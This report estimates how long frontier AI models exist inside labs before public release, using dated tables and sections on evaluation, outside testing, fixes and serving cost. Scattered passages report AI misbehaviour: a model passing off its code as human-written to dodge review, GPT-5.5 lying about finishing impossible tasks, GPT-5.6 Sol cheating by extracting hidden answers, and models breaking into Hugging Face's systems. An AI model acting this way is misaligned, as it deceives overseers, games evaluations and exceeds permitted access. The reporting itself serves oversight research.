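# The Lag Between Frontier AI Models Inside Labs and Their Public Release

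## What the release lag is and which dates measure it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models, and the companies that build them, called labs, have working versions before the public can use them. The release lag is the calendar time from a stated starting point inside the lab, such as the end of the model's main training run, to a stated form of public access. It matters to anyone who judges the state of AI, or the race between labs, from public products, because those products date from an earlier point in a lab's work. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft have published most of the relevant dates for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, but the lag still ranges from five to twenty-one months depending on which dates one picks.

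In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the lab shapes how the model reasons, answers and refuses. Throughout training, the lab saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at a given point, and it can test or use them before training ends. Internal deployment begins when the lab makes the model available to its own staff for real work. The lab then announces the model, gives limited access to selected partners or approved users, and finally moves to general availability, when any paying or free user in the countries served can use it. Labs do not always follow this order. For example, people were using GPT-4 through Microsoft's search engine Bing five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

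People often confuse the release lag with two other quantities. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability, at one moment, between a lab's best unreleased model and its best public one, so it is measured in benchmark points rather than months. The release interval is the time between one public release and the next. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, an interval of seven weeks. That interval does not show how long GPT-5.5 had existed before its release. If a lab finished a new model every two months and held each one for six, the public would see a release every two months, while the lab would have about three finished models that nobody outside could use.

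### Dating GPT-4

The starting date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on tests, risks and safeguards that the lab published with the model. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". It must have meant pretraining, because other training continued after that. OpenAI compares an early version, with enough extra training to follow instructions, to a launch version with more training to make it helpful and harmless. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also interprets the date as the end of pretraining and puts it about seven months before release. OpenAI gave the month but not the day, so any lag counted from that date could vary by 30 days.

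The end date is harder to settle, because there are at least five candidates. One is 7 February 2023, when Microsoft (2023) opened a new Bing in limited preview, with a waitlist. Microsoft described the model behind it only as a "next-generation OpenAI large language model", more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. GeekWire reported that Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed on 14 March, the day GPT-4 launched, that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft also told its cloud customers that GPT-4 already powered the new Bing.

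Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the launch on 14 March, and the name of the first version for developers, gpt-4-0314, includes the date. GPT-4 became generally available that day to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid tier of OpenAI's chatbot, under a usage cap. Access was limited for developers, who had to join a waitlist for the API, the interface through which other software calls the model.

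People who did not want to pay could use GPT-4 through Bing. Morris (2023), in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*, found on 16 March that there was virtually no wait left, and Microsoft (2023) dropped the waitlist on 4 May. API access took longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) dates to 6 July, opened access to every existing developer with a history of successful payments, and OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of that month. OpenAI later gave July as the month GPT-4 became generally available to all developers. Free ChatGPT users had to wait until OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) on 13 May 2024, when they received GPT-4o, a different model of the same class.

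| End point | Date | Lag from the end of pretraining (August 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, limited preview | 7 February 2023 | 160–190 days (5.3–6.2 months) |
| Announcement and ChatGPT Plus | 14 March 2023 | 195–225 days (6.4–7.4 months) |
| Bing without a waitlist | 4 May 2023 | 246–276 days (8.1–9.1 months) |
| API, existing paying developers | 6 July 2023 | 309–339 days (10.2–11.1 months) |
| Free ChatGPT, through GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 621–651 days (20.4–21.4 months) |

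All of these lags start from the end of pretraining. The first internal deployment would be a better starting point for studying what a lab can do with a model before outsiders have it, but that date is missing for GPT-4. OpenAI wrote at launch that it had been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate AI outputs, but it did not say when it had started.

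The answer would also depend on what counts as internal deployment. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Under that definition, use by OpenAI's support staff is enough to begin GPT-4's internal deployment, which ends once Microsoft's customers get access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately depart from this definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They count a model as internally deployed when a lab uses it for privileged tasks, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that shape the lab's own research or infrastructure, such as AI research, model evaluation or generating training data. Support and sales work would not count under their definition, but evaluating AI outputs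 probably would.

The lag can also be measured from when the launch version first existed. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on that version on 10 March 2023, four days before launch. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested earlier versions for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources, never had access to the launch version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. By this measure, the lag was at least four days and perhaps not much more.

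The "six months" often cited for GPT-4 is the time OpenAI spent on alignment and safety work, not the release lag. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, and in the system card that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. It gave no start date in either. The period is a little shorter than the time from pretraining to launch, and OpenAI adds in a footnote that some of the safety work, on earlier checkpoints, began before those six months.

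The six months could be a delay, in which a finished GPT-4 sat unreleased while OpenAI tested it, or they could equally be the time OpenAI needed to turn a raw text predictor into a usable product, with safety testing running alongside and adding little to the schedule. OpenAI's description lends some support to the second explanation. The pretrained model needed careful prompting even to answer a question, and the outside experts who probed it for flaws found it hard to work with. But OpenAI also gave its worry about a race between labs as one reason for taking six months, so at least part of the wait seems to have been a choice. Separating the two would require the date on which GPT-4 first became good enough to ship, which OpenAI did not give in either document.

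### When the capability arrives in another model

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table dates the arrival of a capability rather than a particular model. In March 2023, OpenAI hoped to offer some free GPT-4 queries "at some point". Fourteen months later, OpenAI promised free users "GPT‑4‑level intelligence" from a newer, faster model in *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. Free users had a message limit, after which ChatGPT switched them to GPT-3.5.

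The claim that GPT-4 and GPT-4o are equally capable is reasonably well supported. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4o 128.8. Their 90% confidence intervals, 120.8 to 130.1 and 124.2 to 130.7, mostly overlap.

The lag of a capability therefore ends when any model with at least that ability first becomes available in the stated form. This lag can be much longer than the model's own, or shorter if a rival releases something equally good while the first lab is still holding its model back. It can also end even if the model is never released, because the lab may put the same abilities into a successor. The lag also depends on the form of access. The first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to score above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's list was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released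 on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's launch.

Parts of one model can also have different lags. OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that accepts both text and images, but in March 2023 it released only text input and kept image input as a research preview, which it was preparing with a single partner. OpenAI added image input to its developer platform later that year, alongside the preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so the March 2023 release date applies only to text input.

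### From months to capability

A lag in months can serve to estimate a capability gap:

gap = rate of progress × lag

Let P(t) be the score of the best public model at time t, and let L be the lag in years. If the lab's best internal model at time t becomes the best public model at t + L, its score is P(t + L), and the gap is P(t + L) − P(t). When P rises linearly at r points a year, the gap is r × L at any date. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the top ECI score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lag corresponds to a gap of 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points, and a seven-month lag to about 8. The rate describes the frontier across all labs, so applying it to a single lab assumes that the lab improves at the same rate.

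A difference of 3.5 points is slightly more than the 3.1 points between GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) and its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7). It is also about the size of the measurement error. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, roughly three points either way, so a comparison of one internal model with one public model could easily miss a three-month lag.

The formula assumes steady progress, but an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. GPT-4's seven-month lag equals about 4.7 points at the old rate and more than 8 at 14 points a year.

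Over short periods, the best public score rises in uneven steps rather than along the trend line. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, it rose by 0.3 points. In the twelve weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1-mini in September, it rose by 6.6, about double what the formula gives for twelve weeks at the current rate. A lab with an unreleased model that makes the next big step is ahead by the whole step, even if only briefly. The capability gap can also grow while the lag stays constant, if AI begins to speed up AI research. Buck, whose median guess is that working inside an AI company gives about 2.5 months of foresight, likewise notes that far more happens in two months when progress is faster.

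This calculation also depends on the lag's starting date, which should be when the lab first has a model roughly as capable as the one it will release. For GPT-4, the end of pretraining was a defensible date, since OpenAI thought the model's capabilities came mainly from pretraining and found that later training on human feedback did not improve its exam results. That date is less suitable for newer models. Epoch AI noted that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which labs apply after pretraining. A reasoning model fresh from pretraining lacks much of the ability it will have at release, so counting the lag from that day overstates the gap. The first internal deployment is a better starting point for these models, if the lab discloses its date.

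## What happens to a model between training and release

After pretraining, a lab post-trains the model, lets its own staff try it, tests it for capability and danger, and lets outsiders test it. It then fixes the problems they found, reduces the cost of running the model, sets aside chips to serve users, chooses a price and launches. Many of these steps overlap, so the release lag is shorter than the sum of their durations. It depends on the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. If post-training takes twelve weeks and a four-week evaluation starts at the end of week ten, the evaluation delays the launch by only two weeks.

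Labs rarely publish how long each step takes. Outside testing is the main exception, because testers often state when they received a model and how long they had it.

### Post-training and internal use

Post-training, which uses both human and automated feedback, yields many checkpoints for the lab to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, lists those the company tested: several with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, and the release candidate. Some did better on biology and chemistry tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic assessed the risks using the highest score any checkpoint had reached.

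Anthropic did not say how long post-training took. The training data included web pages from as late as May 2025, so pretraining cannot have ended before then. Everything after pretraining, up to and including the launch, therefore took at most about nine months.

Staff can start using a model as soon as a checkpoint is good enough to help them, while post-training continues. Their use produces bug reports, logs of misbehaviour and opinions about what the model can do, and those opinions now matter for the launch decision. Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated thresholds for short research tasks, so the scores could no longer rule out that it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees instead, and none thought it could. Anthropic relied on similar evidence for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5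 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for approved partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, staff used the model extensively before release and it did not seem close to replacing them. In one failure Anthropic listed, the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

OpenAI also uses internal work to test its models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it ran the model through more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

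A lab can also hold a model back from its own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules. If these checks delay the first internal deployment by two weeks but do not change the public release date, the lag measured from that deployment is two weeks shorter.

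### Evaluation and the decision to launch

Labs score checkpoints on capability and safety evaluations, then use the scores to write a judgement of what could go wrong and which safeguards the model needs. This step can stop a launch. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had specialist teams test for biological, cyber and autonomy risks and write a report, which a separate internal team then criticised. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decision to release the model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic already applied to earlier models. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed a higher threshold, it would have needed further safeguards.

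Labs save time by testing early checkpoints. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for the slow work with human experts, and ran the automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final model. It expected the two versions to have similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly. That assumption is reasonable when the later training mostly changes style and refusals, but less so when it adds ability.

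More chips can shorten some tests. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, prompts that defeat its safeguards across many requests, used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. That would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s, or 70 hours on 10,000.

Other tests are hard to shorten. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes campaigns lasting several days in which the model searched for software flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 worked on a genomics project for over a week, largely on its own. To see how a model behaves on the seventh day of a task, a lab has to wait seven days, however many copies it runs in parallel. As models work for longer without help, the minimum time for a realistic test grows.

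Anthropic disclosed that its staff, working under time pressure, had relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that same model. Anthropic judged the risk small in this case but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to interfere with its own evaluation.

### How long outside testers get

An outside tester typically receives one or more checkpoints through an API, sometimes with filters switched off, and returns findings that the lab may summarise in the system card. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, measures what models can do on their own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without guardrails. For GPT-5, OpenAI had also answered a checklist about whether the test results could be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August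 2025* (2025).

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, has the fullest list of testing periods. Its figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 match the labs' system cards. Its figure of seven days for GPT-4.5 matches METR's account, archived by Longterm Wiki, of getting access a week before release. Its dates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 rely on miclchen's quotations from METR's reports and Anthropic's system card.

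The business-day figures in the table assume that "days" means calendar days unless the tester specified working days. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Model and release date | Tester | Testing period | Business days | First known outside checkpoint to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 7 days |
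| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | 28 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 12 days (Apollo Research's checkpoint) |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | 21 days |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. None of the testing periods in the table was that long, though GPT-4.5 came out before the Code existed. GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before release, and spent three of those four weeks on the evaluation. The table shows that outside testers had little time. UK AISI had Opus 4.6 for three days, too short to complete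 a single week-long run. Total evaluation time may still have reached 20 business days, because the labs start their own tests before outsiders do.

Published sources give less detail about how long external evaluators tested several newer models. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 mentions only a "brief initial testing window" for UK AISI, during which it made progress towards a universal jailbreak. METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol report on 26 June 2026 without any access dates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September 2026, but does not give its length.

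### What a tester's first checkpoint date proves

The date a tester first received a checkpoint gives a lower bound on how long the model existed before release. METR first received a GPT-5 checkpoint 28 days before the public release, so some version of the model existed for at least that long. The true figure must be higher, because OpenAI first had to train that checkpoint and prepare it for METR.

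How far the true lag exceeds this lower bound depends on when the lab chose to involve outsiders. OpenAI began giving early versions of GPT-4o to red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, at the beginning of March 2024, more than two months before its launch on 13 May. That bound is over twice as long as GPT-5's, but OpenAI may just have started outside testing at an earlier stage of training, rather than kept GPT-4o for longer. For Opus 4.6, the first checkpoint date and the training data together show only that release came between 12 days and about nine months after pretraining ended. The lower bound is too loose to estimate the lag, and averaging such bounds across models would mostly measure the labs' testing habits.

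The bound may also apply to a different version of the model from the one the public received. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI noted that both differed slightly from the model it released two weeks later. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

### Whether outside testers can stop a launch

Outside testers inform the decision to launch but do not make it. Apollo Research received checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It saw no severe misalignment, but thought the model's behaviour revealed little because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because better experiments would have taken a long time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this, wrote that the testing was evidence neither for nor against the model's alignment, and released the model ten days after Apollo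 received the second checkpoint.

A clear finding of deception does not necessarily delay a launch. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo did not find a substantially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI released the model.

More testing time does not guarantee a usable result. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers, that its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust and relied partly on benchmark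 scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

Customers also test models before release, mostly for usefulness. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners. The payments company Stripe reported using Fable 5 to complete a change across 50 million lines of code in one day. Stripe estimated that the work would have taken a team over two months by hand. These trials can reveal problems that a lab's own staff would miss, and they give the lab testimonials for launch day.

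### Fixes

Evaluation and trial use reveal failures in the model. The lab can respond to each one by retraining the model, adding a filter around it, changing its standing instructions or accepting the failure. OpenAI describes a cycle for GPT-5.6 in which staff reproduce a reported jailbreak, apply a fix and test again. Each round can delay the launch, especially if the fix changes the model itself, because earlier test results then no longer fully apply.

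Fixes outside the model are usually quicker than retraining. Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation, and left changes to training for future models.

Anthropic also added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It deliberately made the classifiers broad so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them, but most questions about biology and chemistry still went to the older model, so the release lag for Fable 5's abilities in those subjects continued after 9 June. Two days after launch, Anthropic reported changes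 to the safeguards that cover frontier AI development.

### Serving cost and scarce chips

A model can pass every test and still be too expensive to offer widely. The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a lab can serve is roughly:

tokens per second = number of chips × tokens per second per chip

A model that needs twice as much chip time per token can serve only half as many tokens on the same chips. If users want more than that, the lab can make the model more efficient, take chips from other uses, reduce demand through prices and limits, or wait.

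After training a model, engineers try to make it more efficient, so that they can get nearly the same answers with less computation. Common methods are to store the parameters in lower precision, process many users' requests together, or distil the model, which means training a smaller one on its outputs. Engineers can do much of this while safety testing continues, but changes to the model itself may require new tests.

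Anthropic's prices suggest how far costs can fall. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later, it offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models of the same class, at less than half the price. A price also includes a profit margin, so the share of the difference that came from efficiency is unknown.

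The chips also have other uses, including training, research and running older models. R&D World argued in April that a shortage of computing capacity was probably one reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, in addition to the safety reasons the company gave. The evidence it cited was circumstantial. In March, OpenAI had closed its video generator Sora, saying it needed the chips for coding, business customers and an unreleased model. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw. Anthropic's chatbot had also been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days, an availability of 98.73%.

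None of this proves that Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview more widely if it had had more chips. The evidence is much stronger for Fable 5, because Anthropic itself tied subscribers' access to capacity.

### Price and launch

Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. At those rates, an agent that reads 5 million tokens and writes 500,000 costs $75, of which $50 is for input and $25 for output. Anthropic argued that a more capable model could still cost less per completed task. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi considered Fable 5 the best public model, but slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8 and often not worth the difference.

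Developers and businesses that paid by use had full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions at no extra charge only until 22 June. From 23 June, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it, until Anthropic had enough capacity to make it a standard part of subscriptions again. A US government order interrupted this schedule, and Anthropic suspended access to the model and later restored it.

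Fable 5 counts as generally available from 9 June, but the plan gave subscribers who would not pay extra two weeks of access, with no date for its return. Reports of a release lag should therefore specify a price as well as a form of access. On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, described as pitched to match or beat Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 adds that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. For tasks on which the two models were equal, people willing to pay Opus prices but not Fable prices waited about six weeks longer for that capability.

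Launch can take from a day to several weeks, and earlier steps may still be running. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in a limited preview, in part because of a government access process that it said should not become the long-term default. During the preview, OpenAI worked with expert organisations and trusted partners to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, and the groups due to follow "in the coming days" were paying ChatGPT customers and API developers, not free users, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

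## How long past models waited and whether the wait has shortened

Published dates allow rough estimates of the release lag for more than a dozen models since 2022. The estimates are about seven months for GPT-4 and ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which are the two best-known early cases. For many models from 2025 and early 2026, the estimates are only a few weeks. The lag has probably shortened since GPT-4, but by less than the difference between these estimates, because the early ones start from a much earlier point in a model's development. The change in release frequency is clearer, with labs now releasing models several times as often as they did in 2023.

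The table gives the lag in days where both dates are exact. General availability here means any paying customer could use the model, even if free users could not.

| Model | Starting date and what it marks | General availability | Lag | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pretraining | 14 March 2023 | 195–225 days | Good: OpenAI gave the month |
| o1 | November 2023, press reports of Q* | 12 September 2024 (early versions); 5 December 2024 (full o1) | About 10 or 12 months | Weak: the start marks a line of research, not a model |
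| GPT-4o | Early March 2024, first outside red-teaming | 13 May 2024 | More than 2 months | Good, but only a lower bound |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024, "training" | June or October 2024 | 2–9 months | Weak: version and training stage both unclear |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, first public results | 16 April 2025 | 117 days | Exact dates, but for two different models |
| Six models, GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | Earliest known outside checkpoint of each | February 2025 to April 2026 | At least 7–28 days | Good, but only lower bounds |
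| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first internal use | None; Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June 2026 | 105 days | Exact dates, but for two different models |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026, first published results | 4 September 2026 | At least 34 days | Good, but only a lower bound |
| Gemini 4 Argon | After 21 July 2026, end of pretraining | 13 October 2026 | Under 84 days | Fair: assumes Argon came from the pretraining run Google described in July |
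| Gemini 3.5 Pro | By July 2026, tests with partners | Never | No end | Good: Google cancelled the release |

### Q* and o1

OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before it answers. People usually measure the wait for its release from November 2023, when the press reported on OpenAI research known as Q*. OpenAI released two early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Buck counts the ten months in between as time OpenAI kept o1 secret.

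The November date shows that a line of research existed, but not that OpenAI had a model it could release, since it still had to train and test o1. If training hypothetically finished in May 2024, the model itself waited four months, and the other six months went to research and training. By the same measure, GPT-4's lag would be almost five years, because the first model built with its basic method was OpenAI's original GPT, from June 2018. Q* was probably much closer to o1 than the first GPT was to GPT-4, but the public evidence does not show how close. Buck also dates Q* only to November 2023 at the latest. The method therefore existed at least ten months before o1's release, but the finished model probably waited no longer than that.

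The end date is also debatable. OpenAI released the full o1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December 2024, about twelve months after the reports about Q*, and to developers through the API on 17 December. Epoch AI scores the full model at 142.7 on the ECI and o1-mini at 136.6. The six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, so people who used o1-mini in September had a less capable model than the one OpenAI released in December.

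### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". That places the training between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic had released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and Amodei did not say which he meant. The lag was two to five months if he meant the June version, and six to nine months if he meant the October version.

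Amodei did not define training either. If he meant pretraining, the lag includes all post-training and is comparable to GPT-4's seven months. If he meant the whole process, Anthropic had a finished model for that long before releasing it. The range of 9 to 12 months may also describe the training run itself, which could have begun 12 months earlier and ended 9 months earlier. In that case, the June version came out about two months after training ended. This reading is natural because large training runs take months, but the wording also allows the others.

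The nine-month figure is the least informative. Anthropic may have built the October version by giving the June model more post-training, which would be a normal way to improve it. If so, the nine months from pretraining to October include four in which the public was already using a model from the same pretraining run, so those four months weren't a wait for release.

### o3

OpenAI showed o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the day of the announcement that the company was only then starting safety testing and red-teaming (*OpenAI announces new o3 model*, 2024). These facts do not establish that OpenAI had a finished model in December and spent the four months making sure it was safe.

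However, the model OpenAI released in April was different from the one it had shown in December. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this. The paper is by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested the December version on its benchmark of puzzles that are easy for humans but hard for AI. The December version handled only text, while the April one also accepted images. OpenAI had fine-tuned the April version for chat and other products, and it offered users less computation per question than the December version had used.

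The December version of o3 scored much higher than the released one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December version solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the benchmark's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize could not measure the released model properly at its high setting because it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the benchmark's dataset but did not train the released model on the benchmark directly, so part of the difference may reflect that training rather than ability.

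The model from December therefore has no release date, and the 117 days run from the first public evidence of a result to the day OpenAI began selling a related product with the same name. The interval was shorter for o3-mini, a smaller distilled model that OpenAI announced on the same day and released 42 days later, on 31 January 2025. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as o3's publication date and 16 April 2025 as its release date. Both dates are correct, but they refer to different models, so the time between them is not how long either model waited for release.

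Access also varied by customer. OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and, on the same day, to developers, some of whom had to verify their organisation first. Enterprise and education customers got it a week later. Free users got o4-mini, a smaller model, instead.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

The earliest dated evidence for GPT-6 Astra is from 1 August 2026, when OpenAI published mathematical results from the model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quoted OpenAI describing it as "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) confirms the date. OpenAI launched Astra for selected organisations 33 days later, on 3 September. By the next day, according to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT Plus subscribers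 could use it, but only in Codex and in Work, an agent for longer jobs. Individual subscribers needed the more expensive Pro plan to use it in an ordinary chat. The wait ended on 8 September for customers of Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

The lag is thus 33 to 38 days from the first published results, depending on the form of access. It is longer from the first internal use, which must have preceded those results, but it may not be much longer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, described evaluations from "the past few days" that had revealed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI would probably have discovered these advances earlier if it had had a nearly finished Astra for many months.

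OpenAI also deliberately delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch. The delays included a two-week pause in some of Astra's training, after an incident in which other OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A two-week pause in post-training can add up to two weeks to the lag if the lag is measured from the end of pretraining. It adds nothing if the lag is measured from the day the final checkpoint was ready, because the pause delays the checkpoint and the release equally.

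If Gemini 4 Argon came from the pretraining run that Google described in July 2026, its pretraining ended less than 84 days before release. Google first mentioned Gemini 4 on 21 July, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google called the work its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" and said it was still under way. Google released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Google has not confirmed that Argon came from that run, but The Straits Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that Google described Argon as larger than its previous top models, which is consistent with that.

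The lag for Google's Argon was at least 13 days. When Google announced the model on 30 September, it gave access to selected cybersecurity partners without setting a date for everyone else. Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon* reports that thousands of Google's own developers were already using it and had finished some sizeable pieces of work, including a new version of a video decoder. They must have had Argon for some time before the announcement, so the lag from first internal use was longer.

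Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and was testing it with partners in July, but announced in September that it no longer planned to release it, so there is no lag to measure.

### Whether the lag has shortened

The wait appears to have fallen steeply, from seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1 to one to four weeks for six models from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5. Buck also thinks the lag has shortened. He argues that AI companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluation, and that OpenAI is probably no longer in a position to hold back a leading model for seven months.

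Most of this fall could come from the choice of starting point. Suppose every model goes to staff two months after pretraining ends, to outside testers after five months and to the public after six. Its lag is then six months measured from the end of pretraining, four from internal deployment and one from outside testing. If the only known starting date is the end of pretraining for old models and the start of outside testing for new ones, the lag seems to fall from six months to one even though the schedule hasn't changed. The real data have almost exactly this pattern. Buck's claim is about the time after training and evaluation, which is necessarily shorter than the time after pretraining.

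Comparing models with the same kind of starting date removes this problem but leaves very few cases. GPT-4 was released 195 to 225 days after its pretraining ended, and Argon under 84 days after, if it came from the run Google described in July. This drop of more than half is the best evidence that the lag has shortened, but it compares one OpenAI model with one Google model. Google was also trying to catch up with its rivals at the time, so it may have hurried more than most labs.

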